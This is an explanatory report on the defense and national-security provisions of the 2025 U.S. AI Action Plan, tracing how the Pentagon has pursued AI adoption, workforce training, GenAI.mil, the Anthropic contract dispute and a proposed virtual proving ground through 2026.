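# The defense and national-security provisions of America's AI Action Plan (2025)

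## What does the Action Plan ask of the Pentagon, and how binding is it?

"Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" is a policy document that the White House published on 23 July 2025. It holds roughly a hundred recommendations to federal agencies on artificial intelligence, on subjects that run from data-center permits to chip exports. One section, headed "Drive Adoption of AI within the Department of Defense", recommends five actions for the Pentagon. Other sections add defense and intelligence tasks of their own. (Since September 2025 the administration has called the department the Department of War, but its legal name remains the Department of Defense.)

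The plan began with the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the president's senior advisers 180 days to write an action plan for doing so. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists three authors for the plan: Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, in his second role as national security adviser.

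OSTP first asked the public for ideas, and NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses from a comment period that closed on 15 March 2025. The White House (2025) cited the volume as proof of Americans' deep interest in AI. A senior official later told reporters that the plan reflected these comments, but that is doubtful for the defense provisions. In *AI in every home*, written for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan compared the plan with the comments of some 755 organizations and found that the plan's emphasis on the Pentagon's involvement in AI went beyond anything the commenters had pressed for. Nearly all the individuals who wrote in were worried about copyright.

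The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The Pentagon's section is in the innovation pillar, directly after a section on AI in the rest of the government. This placement fits the section's proposals, which, as CSET observed, mostly concern talent and processes. Few address specific uses in combat.

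When the plan came out, the Pentagon already had a central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The department created it in 2022 to spread data and AI tools across the armed services, combining its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, its data office and its in-house software team.

### The five actions

The Pentagon section opens with the general aim that the United States "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to stay militarily preeminent, and must keep its use of AI secure and reliable. Five actions follow, each a sentence or two long. The full text, reproduced in CSET's database of AI laws and policies as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains no definitions or tests of completion for any of them, so readers have to infer both from the wording.

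The plan says the Pentagon should identify the talent its workforce needs to use AI "at scale", then run training programs based on what it finds. Launching courses before identifying the missing skills would therefore complete only half of the task. The plan gives no measure for "at scale" or for the "effective employment" of AI that the training should produce. It is also unclear whether contractors count as part of the workforce. To complete the task, the department would need an inventory of the skills and posts it requires, and training programs clearly based on that inventory.

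The plan also recommends that the Pentagon "establish" an "AI & Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground", starting with a study of its technical, geographic, security and resourcing requirements. Proving grounds are sites where armed forces test weapons and equipment. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* called the idea intriguing but vague, because "virtual" suggests a simulation while "geographic" requirements suggest a physical location. The outlet asked the White House which it was and got no immediate answer. The study would be only the first step, since "establish" ought to mean creating a working facility where military programs test their systems.

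A third recommendation is that the Pentagon develop a streamlined process for classifying, evaluating and improving workflows, and list those it should automate first. A workflow is the series of steps an organization follows to complete a task. Breaking Defense noted that the military uses the word for war planning as well as paperwork, and the plan covers both, since it refers to "major operational and enabling functions". Once automation of a workflow succeeds, the department "should strive to permanently transition" to the AI version as quickly as practicable. That wording is mostly noncommittal, except for "permanently". The plan sets no accuracy threshold for success and makes no provision for returning to the old method if the AI version later fails. The department could finish the process and the list, but the permanent transitions have no natural end point.

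The item that stood out to CSET was priority access to compute, meaning the processors, data centers and cloud services on which AI runs. The plan recommends that the Pentagon "prioritize" agreements with cloud providers and other companies that would let it use their compute ahead of other customers in a national emergency, so that it can make full use of the technology during "a significant conflict". Those are different triggers, because presidents declare national emergencies fairly often, many of them to impose sanctions, and most have nothing to do with war. The plan also doesn't specify how much capacity the companies would hold ready, what the government would pay or which customers would lose service. It recommends that the Pentagon negotiate for priority access, although Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* (2025) incorrectly reported that the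 plan "grants" it. The department could comply with the literal wording by moving such talks up its list of priorities. A stricter and more useful test is whether it has signed contracts that settle the trigger, the quantity and the price.

The last action concerns the Senior Military Colleges, six institutions where cadets combine military training with an ordinary degree: Texas A&M, Virginia Tech, the Virginia Military Institute, The Citadel, Norwich University and the University of North Georgia. The plan would grow them into "hubs" of AI research and talent, with AI-specific teaching "throughout majors". Breaking Defense confused them with the war colleges, which the Pentagon runs for serving officers and whose curriculum it can set. The Pentagon does not control the Senior Military Colleges, so it can offer them grants or partnerships but cannot order a history department to teach machine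 learning. The words "grow", "hubs" and "foster" set no numerical target. On a literal reading, the action is complete when students in every major at all six colleges encounter AI in their courses.

### Defense tasks elsewhere in the plan

Breaking Defense counted about 19 recommended actions that explicitly cite the Defense Department, of which these five deal with its internal workings. The rest give it a part, often a leading one, in work across the government. The main ones are these:

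- The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence should regularly update joint assessments of how far the national-security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI, and should adapt their own programs accordingly.
- DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, should lead a program on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output), on the control of AI systems and on their robustness against attack. The Pentagon should also help to organize a hackathon in which academics probe AI systems for weaknesses.
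- The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, should help leading AI developers protect their work from hackers, insiders and other threats.
- The Pentagon should share the lead in writing technical standards for high-security data centers, which would run AI on the government's most sensitive data and would have to withstand the most capable hostile states. Agencies should also make more use of classified computing environments.
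- The Pentagon should keep refining its Responsible AI and generative AI guidance. Breaking Defense traced this work from ethical principles that Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first term, adopted, to the detailed checklists that officials built under President Biden.

The plan also gives the Pentagon smaller roles in investing in manufacturing technology, sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, and talking with allies about export controls. The Pentagon depends on other agencies for most of these tasks, so a recommendation could stall even if the Pentagon does its part.

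### Legal force

None of this binds the Pentagon. Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan describe the plan as an advisory document "without force of law", and CSET wrote that its key proposals are "just that — proposals". The plan's own introduction calls them "policy recommendations". The defense actions have no deadlines or funding. DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) pointed out that the text never explicitly assigns any of the new responsibilities to the CDAO. This is a little odd, because the plan does name DARPA for the research program. It leaves the defense secretary to decide who carries out the five internal actions.

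Unlike the plan, an executive order can require officials to act. Executive Order 14179 stated that named officials "shall" submit a plan within 180 days, and they did. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed three more orders, on data-center permits, AI exports and ideological bias in models the government buys. The export order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program. *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a summary by the law firm Akin, describes a supporting role for the Pentagon in that program under the order. None of the three orders set a similar requirement for the five Pentagon actions.

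Even an executive order has limits. Executive Order 14179 is subject to the money Congress provides and creates no rights enforceable in court. A later president can also revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, whereas a statute lasts until Congress changes it. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) gives the example of the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021 as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending. The Act required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to create a framework for managing AI risks, regardless of who was president.

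A White House recommendation still influences departments that answer to the president. OSTP oversees the plan's implementation, the committee noted, and Kratsios knows the Pentagon, having served as its acting research chief in Trump's first term. But OSTP coordinates and advises, and it cannot give the defense secretary orders. Binding instructions on military AI came later, in Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 and in NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026.

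### Reactions in July 2025

Much of the early commentary did not discuss the Pentagon section. Defense One quoted Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project, who called the plan "a critical component" of the technological contest with China, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who said it read "like a wish list from Silicon Valley". Both were judging the plan as a whole. West objected to pressure on states to drop AI rules and to the market power of a few large firms, neither of which bears directly on the five actions. On the defense items, Defense One reported that the military had already used AI in exercises and experiments but had no explicit, continuous virtual environment for testing it, a gap the proving ground could fill.

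The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank concerned with the security risks of advanced AI, gave the most detailed response to the defense items. Its researchers approved of most of them. Cara Labrador called the skills inventory "laudable" and wanted other national-security agencies to copy it. Jam Kraprayoon welcomed the proving ground but argued that it needed test environments and guidance specific to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, because none existed. The Pentagon had just signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of such models. Kraprayoon also wanted formal channels for outside experts to check systems, so that the department would not rely on vendor-led evaluations.

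Bill Anderson-Samways, also of IAPS, praised the proposal for high-security data centers and listed three measures it left out. DARPA would have to fund new research on securing AI hardware and its supply chain. The Pentagon would have to vet and monitor the staff of the private firms that build the sites. The administration would also have to make clear that contractors must use these data centers for military AI, including for training and fine-tuning, because an attacker can tamper with a model at those stages too. Without that requirement, contractors could avoid the security standards by using other data centers.

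In *Noteworthy* (2025), researchers at the Center for a New American Security annotated passages of the plan. Their defense comments cover only the tasks the Pentagon shares with other agencies, not its five internal actions. Vivek Chilukuri supported the joint assessments of AI adoption, arguing that intelligence agencies usually study other countries, the Commerce Department studies the United States, and the two analyses are rarely combined. Caleb Withers welcomed national-security agencies demanding interpretable and robust systems instead of accepting whatever the market offers. Janet Egan supported helping AI companies guard against foreign theft but thought mandatory security requirements might eventually be necessary.

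The sharpest doubt was about whether agencies would carry out the plan. Jenny Marron of IAPS pointed out that the three executive orders of 23 July all promoted AI development, and that no order covered the security measures. With budgets and staff shrinking across the government, Marron expected agencies to make trade-offs, and asked what would push them to act on the security measures. In ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 3* (2025), published nearly four months after the plan, Owen Daniels of CSET wrote that implementation details "remain to be seen". Daniels's colleague Jessica Ji warned that CAISI, which has a part in several of the defense tasks, might struggle to do everything the plan assigned it.

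### The Wilson Center's audit

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, is the broadest check on progress. It divides the plan into 103 recommendations and sorts them by what the public record showed about each as of 27 August 2026.

| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
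| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The auditors gave credit only for steps they could confirm from public evidence, but "completed" means only that the administration has produced an administrative output, such as guidance or a procurement vehicle, whether or not anything has changed as a result. The Wilson Center acknowledges this, and found the record strongest where a department can satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and weaker where success depends on construction, appropriations or the agreement of companies. The audit also counts some work that began before the plan, so a "partly implemented" rating is weak evidence that the plan caused anything. For example, the Energy Department had identified 16 possible data-center sites by April 2025, before the plan was published.

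The Wilson Center's written analysis does not assess any of the five Pentagon actions individually. Its evidence on national security comes from the shared tasks and later directives, including CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models, NSPM-11 and a second memorandum on cloud security. On secure computing, it describes an initial NIST draft that analyzes threats to AI data centers and offers basic recommendations, still some way short of the standards the plan called for. It also reports that the agency in charge of nuclear weapons has opened its first enterprise cloud authorized for secret nuclear data, though the agency publishes no figures on its use.

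Public evidence is a poor measure of progress on this part of the plan, because the Pentagon could have drawn up its list of workflows or signed a wartime contract for compute without publishing either. The Wilson Center acknowledges, in discussing biosecurity, that some work may be going on out of public view. A "not publicly verifiable" rating for a defense item could therefore mean either secret progress or no progress.

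## How has the Pentagon spread AI, automated work and trained its people?

The Pentagon's main orders on AI since the Action Plan are in its AI strategy, a six-page memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, he told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, "aligned with America's AI Action Plan". That phrase is weak evidence that the plan caused what followed. The strategy covers hiring, training and workflows, but it doesn't list the plan's five actions or mention the Senior Military Colleges. Unlike the plan, though, it contains orders, many of them with deadlines.

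### The January 2026 strategy

The strategy is built around seven Pace-Setting Projects. Several involve AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision.

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Pair elite units with technology developers to test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Use agents in battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes |
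| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up AI-enabled simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Give all three million staff access to leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | Write a playbook for building agents that do administrative work |

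Each project has a single leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research. Hegseth wanted a first demonstration with real users within six months, by 9 July 2026. At least one project had launched by then, according to Executive Gov, which reported that Agent Network scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, while humans make the targeting decisions. Every service, combatant command and defense agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the seven.

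The strategy gave the CDAO new power to order the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and an office that refuses has seven days to justify itself. The CDAO must also measure how quickly the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the usage and mission measures, which gives program managers a reason to report high usage. On safety, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

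The CDAO's new duties also include arranging for vendors' latest models to reach the military within 30 days of public release. The experience with ChatGPT suggests this will be hard, even though approving a new supplier should take longer than updating a model already in use. OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), on 9 February, that its chatbot would join the Pentagon's platform. It went live nearly seven months later, on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

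### GenAI.mil and its users

GenAI.mil is a portal through which service members, civilian staff and contractors use commercial AI models on government computers. The Pentagon launched it with Google's Gemini on 9 December 2025, a month before Hegseth made it a Pace-Setting Project. Staff learned of it from a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI", and a senior Army official told DefenseScoop that colleagues wondered whether their computers had been hacked. Within two months, five of the six military branches had made it their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini at the end of August 2026, both cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

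The department was using generative AI well before the plan, though the plan may have sped up its adoption. The CDAO had already signed its contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers, and staff already had models that the Air Force's research laboratory and other offices had built.

Officials have given many figures for GenAI.mil's growth, and the figures measure different things.

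| Date (2026) | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| February | Over 1 million | Unique users since launch |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" |
| 23 June | Over 1.6 million | Personnel who "have used" the platform |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | Personnel who "have used" the platform |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | People who use it "pretty much every day" |
| 24 September | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

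The February figure comes from the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The first June figure comes from a talk by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, which DefenseScoop covered in *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported the figure as 1.5 million "daily users". That is almost certainly wrong, because eleven days after Michael spoke, the CDAO (2026) put the number who had ever used the platform at just over 1.6 million. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that in September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, estimated that half a million people used it almost daily.

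The claimed 1,775% rise is from 80,000 users to 1.5 million. The arithmetic is right, but the starting point is questionable. Michael dated the 80,000 to December 2025, when GenAI.mil launched, whereas Mazol dated it to the start of Trump's second term, almost a year earlier. Either way, the figure compares people using various older tools with people who have tried a platform that appeared on everyone's desktop. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, divided the 1.5 million by a workforce of 3.5 million and put adoption at about 43%. Mazol used a workforce of 3 million, which would put adoption at 50%.

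The last figure in the table is hard to reconcile with the others. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported it two days after Mazol said that only 1.7 million people had ever used the platform. Mazol may have been quoting an old number, since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same total in early July. If the weekly figure is right and counts individual people, more than half the workforce now uses the platform.

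Usage is weak evidence of the quality of the work. Michael said that AI could cut the drafting of a report to Congress from 200 staff hours to five, and Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon official, said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. These are anecdotes from officials with an interest in the program's success, and Rogelberg concluded that quality was still an open question. The mission-impact measures that Hegseth ordered would be better evidence, but nearly all the figures officials quote in public are counts of users and agents.

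### Automating workflows

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the list of priority workflows that the Action Plan called for. In September 2026, 14 months after the plan, Harper reported that the CDAO's head, Cameron Stanley, said the department was looking at how to map the workflows its agents would carry out. This suggests that the department had not finished sorting its workflows, the first step in the plan. Hegseth's strategy doesn't require a list. It favors competition among small teams over central planning, and directs the department to redesign its workflows around AI instead of adding AI to the existing ones. A Joint Staff official monitors "workflow optimization" and reports to Hegseth every quarter.

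Much of the automation so far has come from individual employees. In spring 2026 GenAI.mil added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets people with no coding experience build agents. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* gives example tasks such as writing after-action reports and analyzing financial data. An official told Breaking Defense (2026) that staff built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks and ran them 1.1 million times. That averages about 11 runs per agent, but a popular agent can account for thousands, so many of the others must have had hardly any. By late June the CDAO counted "hundreds of thousands" of agents.

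Enterprise Agents, the Pace-Setting Project closest to the plan's idea, is meant to work out how the department can build and deploy agents quickly and securely for administrative work. So far, the public record shows more preparation than results. In a company statement republished by AI Spectrum India, the contractor Agile Defense announced a one-year CDAO prototype contract, initially worth $2 million, to build agent-based workflows. The CDAO has also begun releasing its own agents. Glassman connected the push for agents with staff cuts, telling DefenseScoop (2026) that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through its resignation program and that the pressure to shrink would continue.

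Two other efforts deal with particular workflows. The GenAI.mil Task Force, led by two captains, places technical experts in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to help them fit AI into their routines (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*). In October 2026 the Pentagon started a pilot that uses AI to manage the classification and declassification of sensitive information. The memo behind it blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Officials picked one troublesome process to automate, as the plan intended, but a pilot is still far from the permanent transition that the plan called for after a success.

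Automating work before anyone has evaluated it is also risky. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration* quotes a warning that if you automate a "crappy process", you "still have a crappy process". The plan would have guarded against this by putting evaluation and improvement before automation.

### Hiring and training

Hegseth gave each part of the department 60 days to submit a plan for hiring and developing AI talent, and the under secretary for personnel another 30 days to approve, reject or change it. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce* describes one result, a plan for the Air Force and Space Force to speed up hiring, look for financial incentives and let experts advance without becoming managers. All personnel would learn the basics of AI, and people in AI jobs would have to prove their skills instead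 of just completing a course. The Air Force said it had written the workforce plan under Hegseth's strategy, so the Action Plan's influence was at most indirect.

The Pentagon has broadened its approach to AI training over time. A Department of Defense AI education strategy that predates the Action Plan directed new money first to senior leaders and the teams that build AI systems. GenAI.mil then gave everyone in the department access to AI, and training has lagged behind. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up for training on the platform, about 3% of the users he claimed that day, and that there was a waiting list. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, Congress also required the department to include AI content in its mandatory training.

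Trump went further in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. It gives the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to "develop and implement" an AI for National Security Curriculum. The courses should teach staff to use AI within the rules and keep them up to date on what the latest systems can and cannot do. The government's personnel office has until the same date to "initiate efforts", which might mean as little as holding one meeting, to set up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of outside experts whom agencies could call on. The memorandum requires no public report on either task, so the public might not know if a deadline were missed.

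The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) saw the reserve as an admission that the government cannot permanently employ all the AI experts it would need in a crisis. It welcomed the idea but thought policymakers were not going far enough. None of these measures is the skills inventory that the Action Plan asked for, though the services' talent plans could become one if the Pentagon combined them and based its courses on the result.

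### The Senior Military Colleges

Since the Pentagon does not run the six Senior Military Colleges, it needs money or partners to influence what they teach. The clearest new course has come from Amazon Web Services, which in fall 2025 chose Virginia Tech's Corps of Cadets to lead a pilot that trains cadets and civilian students in generative AI. Cogbill, a colonel who helps run the university's leadership center, wrote that the pilot "directly answers" the Action Plan's call.

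The largest potential source of support is the National Security and Defense AI Institute, which Section 224 of the 2026 NDAA provides for under the Pentagon's leadership. Senator John Cornyn's office said in *Pres. Trump Signs Cornyn Bill to Advance Defense Innovation & Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the measure would codify part of the Action Plan. The Pentagon does not appear to have chosen a host. WTAW's *Texas A&M Is In The Running For A Federal Military Institute* reported Texas A&M's interest, and the university argues on its *Federal Funding Opportunities* page that it is the ideal site. Even if Texas A&M wins, the other five colleges would have no institute, and research funding does not by itself put AI into every major.

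Other funding has little to do with the plan. Texas A&M received a federal grant of $1,997,970 in July 2026 for AI and cybersecurity training, but Senator John Cornyn's office (2026) traced the program to a 2014 law, and the National Science Foundation pays for it. The Citadel's *Faculty Research in Artificial Intelligence* page describes summer grants that the college's provost funds. The Pentagon's cyber institute program with all six colleges is also older than the plan. Under that program, the Pentagon gave Virginia Tech $2.8 million to keep developing its institute, according to Augusta Free Press' *Virginia Tech receives $2.8 million grant from the Department of Defense*.

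### The dispute with Anthropic

The biggest fight over the Pentagon's adoption of AI has been about who sets the limits on its use. Hegseth's strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and it gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon had planned to add to GenAI.mil, insisted that contracts rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, designated the company a supply-chain risk in early 2026 and told staff to remove its products from national-security systems, and Anthropic sued.

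In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for operational use of their AI tools: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. NSPM-11 then directed agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful mission. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for how the military uses AI, and government lawyers argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But "lawful" can be a loose limit. The main Pentagon rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the department itself can rewrite, and NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days. A contractual ban would still apply after a rewrite, but it would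 also let a private company decide a question of military policy, which is an odd arrangement. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks Congress should set the limits, at least on domestic surveillance. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen wrote that the standoff had left open whether companies, the executive, the courts or Congress have the authority to set them.

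Courts have ruled differently on two parallel designations of Anthropic that the government made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for the company, finding that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's security argument. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

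Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, questioned how the country gains from losing the technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. He saw more continuity than change in NSPM-11 as a whole, since Biden's memorandum had also held humans in the chain of command accountable, but he questioned whether this White House would respect the checks that make accountability work. The privacy group EPIC was much harsher. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it objected that Trump's version came with no framework, whereas Biden's came with one that banned some uses and required extra scrutiny of others. EPIC also criticized language protecting the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections cover noncitizens too.

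The two assessments are compatible because Horowitz was judging the principle and EPIC was judging the detailed rules. EPIC is right that the memorandum does not list banned uses, but the memorandum does order a separate policy on governing AI in national-security systems, due in early September 2026. The strength of that policy matters more than the general promises in NSPM-11.

### From CDAO to Super Intelligence Office

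GovCon Wire reported in early 2026 that Stanley was moving the CDAO, the office in charge of much of this work, from helping other offices adopt AI to delivering it directly. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their titles, websites and reports, and in November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). The new term changes no existing law and marks no technical advance. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts called the term more aspirational than accurate.

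The office's website redesign has had more practical effect. The old CDAO site named nine leaders, including the heads of warfighting, intelligence and enterprise work. By late November, the new site named only Stanley and his deputy, Andrew Mapes. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven, the military's main AI system for command and intelligence. Vincent also cited an anonymous source who said several senior posts were empty. In his strategy, Hegseth had promised "single accountable leaders" for the Pace-Setting Projects. When Stanley announced the new name, he said existing programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner".

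## Has the virtual proving ground been built?

The Pentagon has probably not built the "AI & Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground". More than 16 months after the Action Plan, there is no public sign that it has settled on a scope, budget, site or responsible office for the project. It has started several other projects that would perform some of the proving ground's functions, including one with a very similar name.

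### What a virtual proving ground would do

The plan doesn't explain how the facility would work, but people who test weapons already use similar ideas. The agenda of ITEA's *AI in Test & Evaluation Forum*, a meeting of testing specialists, describes a "Digital Proving Ground" that reconstructs a test range in software and generates data from digital twins, or simulated copies of real equipment.

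A swarm of drones might have to find missile launchers hidden among decoys while an enemy jams its radio links. Testers could build digital copies of the drones, the terrain and the jammers, then run 10,000 missions, varying the weather, the number of decoys and the strength of the jamming. They would record how often the swarm attacked a decoy, how many drones it could lose before the rest stopped cooperating, and whether any drone left its permitted area. After a software update, they could rerun the same missions to see whether anything had got worse.

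Simulation's main advantage is the number of trials it allows. Suppose the swarm makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 missions. Twenty live flights would have a 98% chance of missing it, whereas 10,000 simulated missions would show it about ten times. Even so, "comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components", according to a Pentagon information center's slides on a new testing guidebook (CSIAC, 2025). Testers therefore have to estimate a system's limits and risks in conditions they never tried.

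A simulation also measures only what its designers put into it. If they underestimate a jammer's reach, all 10,000 results will be too optimistic. Testers need a physical range to learn how real radios interfere with one another, how dust and glare affect cameras, and whether the warheads work. The U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* describes ranges, including Dugway Proving Ground, that drone makers can use even without a government contract. The Army also scheduled an event at Camp Grayling for September 2026 to imitate the electronic warfare in Ukraine. Testers can use results from live flights to correct the simulator.

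The Pentagon's testing office favors combining real and virtual testing. Its guidance on autonomy, outlined on the Department of War's *Autonomous Systems* page, includes "LVC" (live, virtual and constructive) testing, which mixes real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. That might explain why the Action Plan includes a Pentagon study of "geographic" requirements for a virtual proving ground. A combined facility would need land, airspace and permission to jam radio frequencies. But "geographic" could also refer to the location of the servers, and no public document settles the question.

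### The public record

Hegseth's strategy, NSPM-11 and the written analysis in the Wilson Center's audit do not mention the proving ground. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), given to a House subcommittee in May, describes the CDAO's work in detail, including simulation, drone swarms and planned computing centers, but does not mention the proving ground either. Web and news searches turn up no later announcement, but they do not cover the Pentagon's budget books or contract databases, which could list the project under another name.

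Mapes, the CDAO's deputy head, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office had refocused on carrying out both Hegseth's strategy and the Action Plan. But Vincent reported in November that the renamed office had removed details of its current priorities from its website, leaving outsiders with less information.

### The nearest efforts

Three official projects overlap with the plan's idea.

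| Effort | Purpose | Legal basis | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ender's Foundry | Simulate combat to improve teamwork between people and machines and to develop tactics | Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 | First demonstration by 9 July 2026 | Launched by mid-May; demonstration unconfirmed |
| AI sandbox task force | Give staff isolated computing environments for trying out and building AI | Section 1534 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 | Task force by 1 April 2026; briefing to Congress by 1 August 2026 | Unconfirmed |
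| AI test range | Test AI for national-security uses | NSPM-11 | Roadmap by 3 September 2026; no date for the range | Unconfirmed; needs funding from Congress |

Ender's Foundry is the closest project, in technology, to a virtual proving ground. Stanley described it as an advanced simulation environment that draws on data from live exercises, in partnership with DARPA. The strategy also calls for feedback between the simulation, the developers and the forces in the field. But the project's stated purpose is to help troops fight better with AI, whereas testers at a proving ground must also be able to fail a weapon. The same software could serve both purposes, and building a second simulator from scratch would be wasteful. So far, neither the strategy nor Stanley's statement provides for using Ender's Foundry to decide whether a system is fit for use.

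Simulation on this scale was still a weak point in mid-2026. *All Players*, a Defense Innovation Unit call to industry that closed on 8 June, said the department could not rehearse and validate its war plans at the speed and scale modern conflict requires. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, added that the government was building dedicated facilities for virtual training and mission rehearsal. Those facilities might eventually share equipment with a proving ground, but rehearsing a war plan is a different task from testing a weapon.

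The sandbox task force has a more modest purpose. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (Congress, 2025) defines a sandbox as a "secure, isolated computing environment" where people, even those without technical training, can experiment with AI without affecting operational systems. The task force must work out what different parts of the department need, match those needs to existing tools and, where possible, speed up security approvals. It expires on 1 January 2030. Stanley, who chairs it by law, did not mention it in his statement to Congress six weeks after the deadline for setting it up.

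Section 1534 lists testing among a sandbox's uses, but this means testing software without putting operational systems at risk. A developer could check whether the swarm's image-recognition model can tell launchers from decoys in stored photographs. This would not show whether the drones could still do so in smoke, with half of them lost and their radio links jammed. A proving ground has to expose a weapon to the worst conditions it may meet. The law doesn't require sandboxes to simulate terrain, weapons or an enemy, nor does it require a system to pass a sandbox test before it is used in the field.

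The test range in NSPM-11 sounds most like the plan's proposal, and it may turn out to be the same facility under another name. But the memorandum doesn't mention the Action Plan. The September deadline applied only to a roadmap, mainly about access to computing, that "should include" the range. Officials could have met the deadline without choosing a site, and the memorandum doesn't require them to publish the roadmap.

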